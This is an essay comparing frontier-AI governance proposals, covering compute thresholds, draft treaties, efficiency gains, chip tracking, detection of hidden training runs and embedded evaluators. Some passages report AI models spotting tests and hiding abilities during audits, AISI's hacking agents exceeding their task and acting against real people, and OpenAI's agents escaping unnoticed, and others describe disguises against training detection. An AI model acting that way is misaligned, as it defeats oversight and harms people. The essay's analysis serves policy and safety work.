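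Some proposals add higher tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about a twentieth of what Grok 4 used. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would instead subject an international laboratory to the same audits as a company. This seems right, since joint government ownership doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

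The harder disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, they would have developers explain how the model reaches its conclusions, but they admit that nobody can do this yet. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes instead that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. He wants tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

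The Conditional AI Safety Treaty seems to put the burden of proof on both the developer and the institutes. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause applies if they "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. If the institutes find nothing alarming but don't trust their own tests, they aren't convinced that the model is safe and haven't determined that it is dangerous, so it isn't clear whether the developer may continue.

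Researchers also disagree about what kind of treaty to write, and whether to write one. Some prefer a framework convention, like the UN's on climate change, in which countries accept general duties first and negotiate the details later. Others think any treaty is unrealistic soon and would rather strengthen voluntary standards and existing institutions. Scholefield and colleagues chose a treaty because the harms would cross borders, but they concede that governments may not act until they see concrete harm. They would therefore start with measures that countries can adopt now, including incident reporting and rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

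### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, would build an international system gradually out of national laws. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions:

1. Domestic regulation would apply extra scrutiny to models above a compute threshold.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards and check that countries and companies meet them.
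3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation.
4. The US and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

The domestic rules would become stricter in stages. Companies would first tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Regulators could also hold back a finished model until independent tests showed it was acceptably safe.

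To catch secret runs, auditors could collect anonymised reports of how the largest data centres use their chips. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

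Belfield takes 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard and, unlike Miotti, expects the threshold to rise so that it only ever covers a few of the largest runs. But if today's best models are dangerous enough to need an audit, in a few years a company could train an equally dangerous one with less compute and without being audited.

Like the IAEA, the International AI Agency would both spread the benefits of a technology and police it. It could inspect companies and data centres itself. In a rival proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify whole countries and leave them to supervise their own companies. Direct inspection is more intrusive, but it would avoid some of the problems of relying on each country to vouch for its own industry.

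Belfield expects his proposed institutions to develop slowly, perhaps as slowly as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and it took decades to reach its current 178 member states and intrusive inspections. That was a reasonable pace to plan for in 2024, but it looks much too slow if AI companies are a year or two from automating their own research.

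### Chips as the reward for joining

Countries rarely accept inspectors without getting something in return. Under the NPT, countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Belfield would offer access to advanced AI chips. A company that refused oversight couldn't accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run, and a country could import the chips only if the International AI Agency had certified its regulation. Allies that joined the public-private partnership would also share in a project that few of them could afford alone.

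The Secure Chips Agreement would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, then use random audits to track chips as they change owners. The concentrated supply chain helps make this practical. For many steps in making an AI chip, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, while each type of equipment on the nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

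Access to advanced chips should work well as a reward for a country that wants them and can't make them. It gives much less leverage over the countries that control the supply. Nobody could credibly threaten to cut off the US, whose export controls are the starting point for the agreement, and a country with its own growing chip industry has less to gain each year.

It also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield says his four institutions would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working or better algorithms reduced the need for compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued a few months later that pretraining might be reaching a limit and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes that limit look doubtful, but Caputo was right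 that companies were turning to other methods. A rule based only on pretraining compute would miss that change.

The joint allied project is the least like a limit of the four, since its purpose is to build frontier AI. Belfield estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He thinks a shared project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology giant or a single country. However, governments that had spent that much would be reluctant to fail their own model in an audit. The plan also leaves agreements with adversaries until its last phase, and by then China might have concluded that the allies were racing as a team.

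### Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for both the US and China, so neither needs a reward for it. Their second paper, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), covers how such restraint could work. It proposes constraints on both development and deployment that governments can verify, developers can report on and independent auditors can check.

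A simple example, with invented scores, shows why auditing matters to the argument. Suppose a government gives mutual restraint a score of 3, racing alone 2, a race between both countries 1, and restraint while the other country races 0. If *p* is the probability that the other country is holding back, the expected scores are:

restraint = 3*p*

racing = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one half. So a government doesn't need to trust its rival completely, but it does need fairly good evidence, which reports and audits could provide.

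The result depends on the scores. If the government values racing alone at 4 because it expects to win safely and dominate the world, racing scores 1 + 3*p*, which beats restraint at every value of *p*, so no audit of the rival would change its decision. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if both governments believe that winning the race would endanger the winner too.

### Whether auditors can recognise a safe model

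Auditors can count chips and inspect locks. Scholefield's and Belfield's schemes also require them to tell safe models from unsafe ones, as does Martin and Kelly's if its auditors certify that models are safe.

Scholefield and colleagues don't claim that anyone can do this reliably. They describe testing as an immature science, in which changing a prompt's wording can significantly alter a model's score. Testers also can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a leading public tester, as saying that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

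Tests used to be more reliable for ruling out a danger than for confirming one. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be useless to a terrorist in practice. But this assumes that the model performed as well as it could. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and one that does so could hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use, which would make a poor score much less reassuring.

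Other kinds of oversight are also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Auditors with access to a model's internals may be able to make up for some of the loss, which is a good reason to insist on it.

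Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that allowed most testing to resume around the start of October. A body like AISI would run the treaty's model audits, so negotiators would need a rule for what developers may do while the auditors can't test.

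Supporters of a conditional treaty can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the tests don't have to be perfect, because a failed or inconclusive audit can itself trigger a pause. Such a rule would count uncertainty against the developer and give companies a strong reason to pay for better tests. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable ways to slow or stop development.

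The reply works when auditors know that they are unsure. It doesn't help when a model fools them, because they would see a clean result and have no reason to pause development. They could guard against this by treating an audit as inconclusive whenever the model showed signs of suspecting a test. With current models, that might happen so often that the treaty would halt much of frontier development and end up close to MIRI's. If auditors ignored those signs, developers could carry on with models that had behaved well only for the audit.

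## How far each proposal reaches

The rules described so far apply at different stages and measure different things, so it helps to apply them all to one example. A hypothetical American AI company has $10 billion in annual revenue and customers in Europe. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little over half the training compute of Grok 4. It keeps the model in-house for two months while its researchers use it to build a successor. It then uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a much smaller model on the first model's outputs, and releases both.

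### One developer under every rule

The table assumes that every law has fully taken effect and that every bill and treaty has passed as drafted. "Conditions" means that the company may go ahead if it meets a requirement, such as filing a report or passing a test.

| Rule | Trains the large model | Uses it to build a successor | Makes the small copy | Releases both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Conditions: notify the Commission | Conditions, but loosely defined | Conditions: documentation, copyright policy | Conditions: evaluate and reduce risks; recall possible |
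| California, New York and Illinois laws | Conditions: safety framework, state filing | Conditions: send the state risk summaries | Ignores | Conditions: publish a report on the large model |
| June executive order and export controls | Ignores | Ignores, unless controls bar foreign staff | Ignores | May delay |
| Hawley's testing bill | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Conditions: take part in tests of the large model |
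| Amodei's five principles | Conditions: risk assessment; government may block | Delays by 60 to 90 days | Probably ignores | Conditions: outside tests; government may block |
| 20% cap on research compute | Delays: the run must fit within the cap | Delays: AI agents count too | Barely affects it | Ignores |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids if it has a precursor trait | Forbids |
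| Data centre moratorium | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Forbids | Forbids | Conditions: permission in advance | No separate rule |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Conditions: audits; may pause | Conditions: the successor needs audits too | Depends on the threshold | No separate rule |
| Belfield's domestic rules | Conditions: notice, later approval | Ignores, but the successor's run needs approval | Ignores | May delay until tests are done |

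This comparison leaves out OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence because it sets no number to check the model against, and the White House Accord because nobody can enforce it.

Hawley's bill and the June order affect the company only once it wants to release a model. By then it has had two months to work on a better one, so officials might be testing a model that the company is about to replace. Amodei's waiting period would cover at least those two months, and if the outside tests went quickly, customers could be using the large model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

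Under SB 27, the California bill that exempts models below 10^25 FLOP, the company could make the small copy first and use it for research while the large model was on hold. Regulators could object that making the copy was itself research with the large model, though the company would call it product development.

Most of the rules in the table do not apply to the small copy. Its training compute is one six-hundredth of the large model's, a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and half the threshold for MIRI's ban. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could train it in about two weeks. Only the EU's lower tier and MIRI's permit rule apply because of its size. The Sanders bill also applies if the copy has inherited a trait such as the ability to deceive people, which it very likely has.

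A rule has to apply before an open model's weights are published to have much effect on it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. Once people have downloaded the weights, recalling the model from the EU market achieves very little.

Academics rarely train anything near 10^25 FLOP, so the US and EU thresholds mostly don't apply to them. MIRI's draft treaty would affect them, because its research restrictions depend on what people study rather than how many chips they have. Government projects are the bigger gap in coverage. Most duties in the state laws apply only to developers with large revenues, which a military laboratory doesn't have. MIRI's treaty would bind governments, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would ideally cover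 military models too. Barnett warns that states may not let inspectors into sensitive military data centres, so a treaty that formally covers those sites might not do so in practice.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

All the compute thresholds in the table have the same weakness: developers keep learning to do more with less. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years:

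compute needed = original compute ÷ r^t

With *r* = 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP can do after three years what used to take 27 times as much, or 2.7 × 10^25. Developers could then match a model that the EU would once have presumed to pose systemic risk without exceeding the compute threshold in MIRI's ban.

The factor of three comes from a 2024 study that covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. It tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each of several capability levels, and found that this fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 using a weighted average. It forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

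In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 a year if data and model size stay fixed. The choice between these figures makes an enormous difference:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What 10^24 FLOP matches after three years | Time until 10^24 FLOP matches the imagined large model |
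|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4 × 10^24 | 12 years |
| 2024 study | 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.2 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 10^27 | 2.5 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, forecast | 20 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.9 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.4 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that a training run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2029 would match one that takes 10^27 FLOP today, which is twice the compute used to train Grok 4. After about six months, a company could also match the imagined large model with less than 10^26 FLOP, and most duties under the state laws would no longer apply to the new version.

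No single row is very reliable. Epoch AI reports that error bars across the published estimates run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top, and many of the trend lines are fitted to only a few models. Some fits have given implausible rates, such as 30,000 times a year. Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which makes catching up look easier than it is.

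The estimates also lump together different kinds of improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate them by training small models on every combination of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. That is far below Epoch AI's guess, but the experiment left out post-training and synthetic data, and data quality may matter less for big models.

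### Would a cap slow the erosion too?

There is a decent argument that a treaty that stopped training budgets from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that undermine it. Some improvements help mainly in large models, so part of the measured progress may come from larger training budgets rather than new ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The treaty would slow efficiency gains if most progress works the same way.

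The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small for the figures that AI companies use internally. The companies probably compare models trained a year or less apart, which leaves little time for compute to grow. He is guessing at how they measure this and asks them to publish the data.

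A compute cap still helps even if efficiency gains continue at full speed. Training compute is growing about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, a frontier developer's "effective compute" grows 15-fold a year. Freezing raw compute would reduce that to threefold, so a year's growth would take about two and a half years. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the same freeze would stretch a year's growth to only 1.7 years.

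Compute efficiency may be improving faster than the published estimates, which mostly predate 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster this year, which suggests this, although loss also depends on the amount of compute used. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who says that compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

### Capability that training compute doesn't measure

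As training becomes more efficient, each FLOP yields more capability. Developers can also increase capability in ways that a threshold may not count.

Post-training is the most familiar reason that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. Lorica attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. The state laws include post-training in the compute total, which makes the accounting more complete, but the total is still an imperfect proxy. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning improves a model more than a FLOP of pretraining, two models with the same total can differ a lot in capability.

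Computing at the time of use is harder to deal with, because it happens after the regulator has finished counting. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is:

1 − 0.98^200 = 98%

Having a model make many attempts and keeping the best one works well for hacking, where a computer can check each attempt automatically. It works less well for tasks like planning a business, where nobody can easily tell which of 200 answers is best. *Beyond Training* suggests that using more compute when a model runs could give a model trained with 10^24 FLOP a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training.

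That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a general rule. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many of these techniques plateau, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute probably couldn't use most of it. Barnett adds that if a dangerous amount of thinking takes many chips, it may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already watch. Both points are reassuring for now, but models keep getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

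Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. The imagined company's copy used under 0.2% of its teacher's compute, so it would presumably lose more performance. Still, a threshold that counts only the copy's own 5 × 10^23 FLOP leaves out the 3 × 10^26 FLOP used to train its teacher.

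A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the copy's total. That would put the copy above every threshold in the table, along with a student's project trained on a few thousand chatbot answers. MIRI's ban deals with part of the problem by preventing new large teacher models, but existing ones would remain available, including dozens trained with more than 10^24 FLOP.

### Repairing the thresholds

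The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold as efficiency improves. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel meet regularly and use broad capability tests to choose the new figure. For example, if a model needed only 2 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a score that once took 10^24, the limit could fall by a factor of five. The paper notes that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval.

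Falling thresholds quickly become harder to enforce. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the threshold for MIRI's ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in three years, and 16 H100s can do a run of that size in under two days. The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would drop below a single chip after about 14 months, compared with two and a half years at a threefold annual gain. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect inspectors to keep control of known data centres and newly made chips as thresholds fall, though at greater expense. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Belfield's rising threshold would avoid these difficulties, but only because it would regulate less.

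Regulators could use capability tests as the trigger instead of compute. That would catch the small copy if it proved dangerous, however little compute it used. But tests come only after training, and Al Ramiah and colleagues object that they can miss unforeseen risks. Models may also recognise a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake.

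*Frontier AI Auditing* instead uses a relative test, defining frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The test moves with the field, so nobody has to reset a number. But it stops applying to a model once the leaders are more than a year ahead, even if that model could still help someone build a weapon. The test suits rules about who should be audited much better than rules about what nobody should build.

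*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes keeping compute thresholds but setting two of them, such as 10^26 FLOP for any model and 10^24 for models trained to benefit from using a lot of compute when they run. Since leading developers now train most of their models to reason at length, the lower threshold would probably become the main one. Regulators would have many more models to review, most of them harmless.

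Company-level thresholds avoid much of this arithmetic. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating the company, because model-level thresholds designed before reasoning models existed would have missed those models even though they were plainly at the frontier. It also predicts that companies will move towards models that keep learning, which would make it unclear where one model ends and the next begins. A rule for the whole company could cover all four of the imagined developer's steps, including the small copy.

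Its weakness is that it misses smaller developers. A start-up that bought or stole the copy might have no revenue and few chips, and as efficiency improves, small organisations can do more of what now requires a very large company. A spending threshold therefore has to fall over time, for the same reason that a compute threshold does. SB 27 combines the two thresholds and covers only developers that meet both, which spares small firms paperwork but widens the gap in coverage of them.

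How much these errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a rule requiring companies to register large models does little harm if it covers a few too many, and that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until agencies can evaluate models well. Rules that restrict how companies deploy models require weighing costs and benefits more carefully. By that reasoning, 10^26 FLOP is a good trigger for a safety report, but 10^24 FLOP is a rather weak basis for a ban meant to last decades.

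A long ban therefore has to deal with gains in efficiency. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This is difficult because the research takes little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that capacity without monitoring. Testing whether an idea works in a frontier model takes far more, so a cap on training would still hinder that last step.

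Scher doesn't expect the limits to be airtight. His informal guess is that making the research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the pace of progress fell in proportion, a tenth of the effort would turn a tenfold yearly gain into:

10^0.1 = 1.26

The ban would then weaken as much in ten years as it otherwise would in one. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the least promising work would be the first to stop.

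It also assumes that people do the research. Scher and Barnett both warn that AI systems may take over much of it, and an AI researcher is easy to copy and much harder to find than a human one. But Scher also says that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. That would help with the systems inspectors know about, but a copy running on someone's private chips could keep finding ways to train better models with less compute.

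## How breaches would be detected and punished

None of these rules would restrain a developer who could break them unnoticed, or who could easily afford the penalty. Inspectors could look for breaches in six main ways:

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and tracking | Who owns the chips and where they are | Smuggled chips, remote users, what the chips compute | Size and location of computing stocks | Feasible for new chips, patchy for old ones |
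| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small sites, what the chips compute | Few | Usable now for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Hardware, code, records, staff | Undeclared sites, work that nobody recorded | Nearly everything | Needs consent but no new technology |
| Checks on what chips compute | Whether chips are training or serving customers | Undeclared chips, the purpose of the work | Few from a building's meter, more from a sensor beside the chip | Laboratory tests and simulations |
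| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | Whatever lies outside the agreed access | Much of a company's research | Small pilots since October |
| Whistleblower protection | Whatever employees know and will report | Work that few people know about | Whatever the employee discloses | In force in California, from January in Illinois |

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. In a 2025 talk, Scher estimated that about three factories make all the world's logic dies for AI chips, the parts that do the calculating. Inspectors could record everything that leaves these factories. For chips already sold, governments would rely on owners to report what they have, with the police as a backup.

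Export controls have shown how easily chips go missing after the first sale. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He said Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips*). Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

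The hearing suggests that a chip register would have to cover finished computers and every later owner. This evidence is indirect, because export controls mostly restrict sales and don't track each chip throughout its life. Lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies rent restricted chips remotely, so a register would need to record users as well as locations.

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher points out that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a town. But sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored, use only about as much as sixteen homes. A power company wouldn't notice them, and satellite images wouldn't reveal them.

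AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that countries declare. The records would have to be very accurate. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors couldn't account for 1% of them, someone who had gathered the missing 100,000 in one place could reach the treaty's training limit in about seven hours. But a site that large would stand out in satellite images and electricity records.

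### Telling a training run from customer service

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are being used for. An operator might declare that thousands of chips are used only to answer customers' questions, while an inspector suspects that they are being used to train a new model. The same chips can do either job, and the total electricity bill wouldn't show which one they were doing.

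Fluctuations in power use might show whether chips are training a model or serving customers. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, then exchange results, which takes less, and they repeat this cycle about once a second. Customers' requests arrive and finish at different times, so serving them produces no such regular pattern.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding that beat with a meter on the building's power supply. Overheating or faulty chips can slow a run, and so the beat, for seconds or hours. The method follows these changes with a tracking technique borrowed from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

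The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a longer time blurs the beat. For a smooth cycle that repeats *f* times a second, and readings averaged over *τ* seconds, the share of the swing that remains is:

share remaining = | sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*) |

If power draw rises and falls once a second, half-second averages keep 64% of the swing and one-second averages remove it entirely. Hourly figures from a power company would therefore not show the swing.

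In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is too high for constant use, because an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms over the 288 five-minute periods in a day. Using a whole day's readings, Kimpson and colleagues could reduce the rate to 0.1% per run. An agency that tested 100 honest data centres every day for a year would then get about 37 false alarms, few enough to investigate.

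They also tested eight ways to disguise training. Only an extreme form of one worked well, hiding the run in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If that held for larger models, a 29-day run on 1,000 chips would take 56 to 106 days, giving inspectors much longer to find it.

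These results are promising, but every power reading came from a simulated data centre, and nobody has shown that the method works as well in a real one. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can trigger it.

The best real measurements come from a sensor much closer to the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 AI models, in training and in use, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models.

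They then tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. When trained on the other disguises, the software caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. These are good results for one chip running models of up to 21 billion parameters, but a frontier run uses many thousands of chips and much larger models.

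A cheaper option is to use the chip's readings of its power and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, and on other kinds of work. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method's accuracy averaged 98.2% but was only 42.6% on the hardest disguise. The bigger problem, they say, is that the operator's own software reads these figures and could report false ones. An inspector's own sensor avoids this but requires access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

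Sensors closer to the chips can also expose more. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and in some cases users' text. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal far less, so a company would have fewer reasons to refuse it.

To settle the case, the inspector would need:

- a register showing which chips are in the building
- a tamper-proof meter that the operator doesn't control
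- at least a day of readings
- the operator's record of what the chips were doing
- the right to go in and check when the readings don't match the record

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one way to check the record. Inspectors would store a timestamped hash of all data entering and leaving the data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the hashes.

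Scher suggests rerunning a small sample of the work elsewhere to see if it gives the same results. If 1% of an operator's declared jobs were false and inspectors reran 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

He also describes a way to prevent large training runs instead of detecting them. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips. This would hinder large training runs, which need the groups to exchange results constantly, without much effect on serving customers, which requires barely any communication between groups. He warns that the limits might fail if developers get better at training across slow connections.

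*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the number of chips used for a job as weak evidence for verifying an international agreement, because one operator controls the whole site and can organise the work as it likes.

The distinction between training and use may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike. Reinforcement learning already involves generating huge numbers of answers, much as a model does for customers. A treaty like MIRI's, which bans new training but allows existing models, would therefore depend on a distinction that inspectors may find harder to make each year.

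### Inspectors inside the labs

AI Frontiers proposes avoiding much of this difficulty through "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but not change anything. AI agents would help them search the records.

Inspection is probably the only method that could enforce detailed rules soon, such as a ban on AI agents starting their own training runs. A power meter can't show whether a person or an agent started a run. But inspectors would see only what the company records, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped.

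The proposal would also expose almost every secret a company has. AI Frontiers replies that foreign spies can already steal most of them. That may be true, but Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish most of its key evidence, for fear of helping competitors. It would presumably object much more strongly to giving Chinese officials its code. AI Frontiers also compares the plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads, but inspectors can count warheads without learning how to build better ones, while reading a lab's code may teach them how to build better AI.

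### The first embedded evaluators

Embedding evaluators in AI companies gives outsiders a more limited version of this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

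METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best evidence so far of what such access can achieve, because the access let METR publicly question the company's own account. METR did much of the study before that announcement. Lorica notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. When Anthropic removed evidence, METR had the right to say so and to explain how much its findings depended on the missing evidence.

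OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

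NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to OpenAI employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with that employee. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

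OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and he is right on the published terms.

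Independence is another problem. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories say evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with frontier AI companies. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Whether Accenture meets the forum's condition depends on how much of its other work involves Anthropic.

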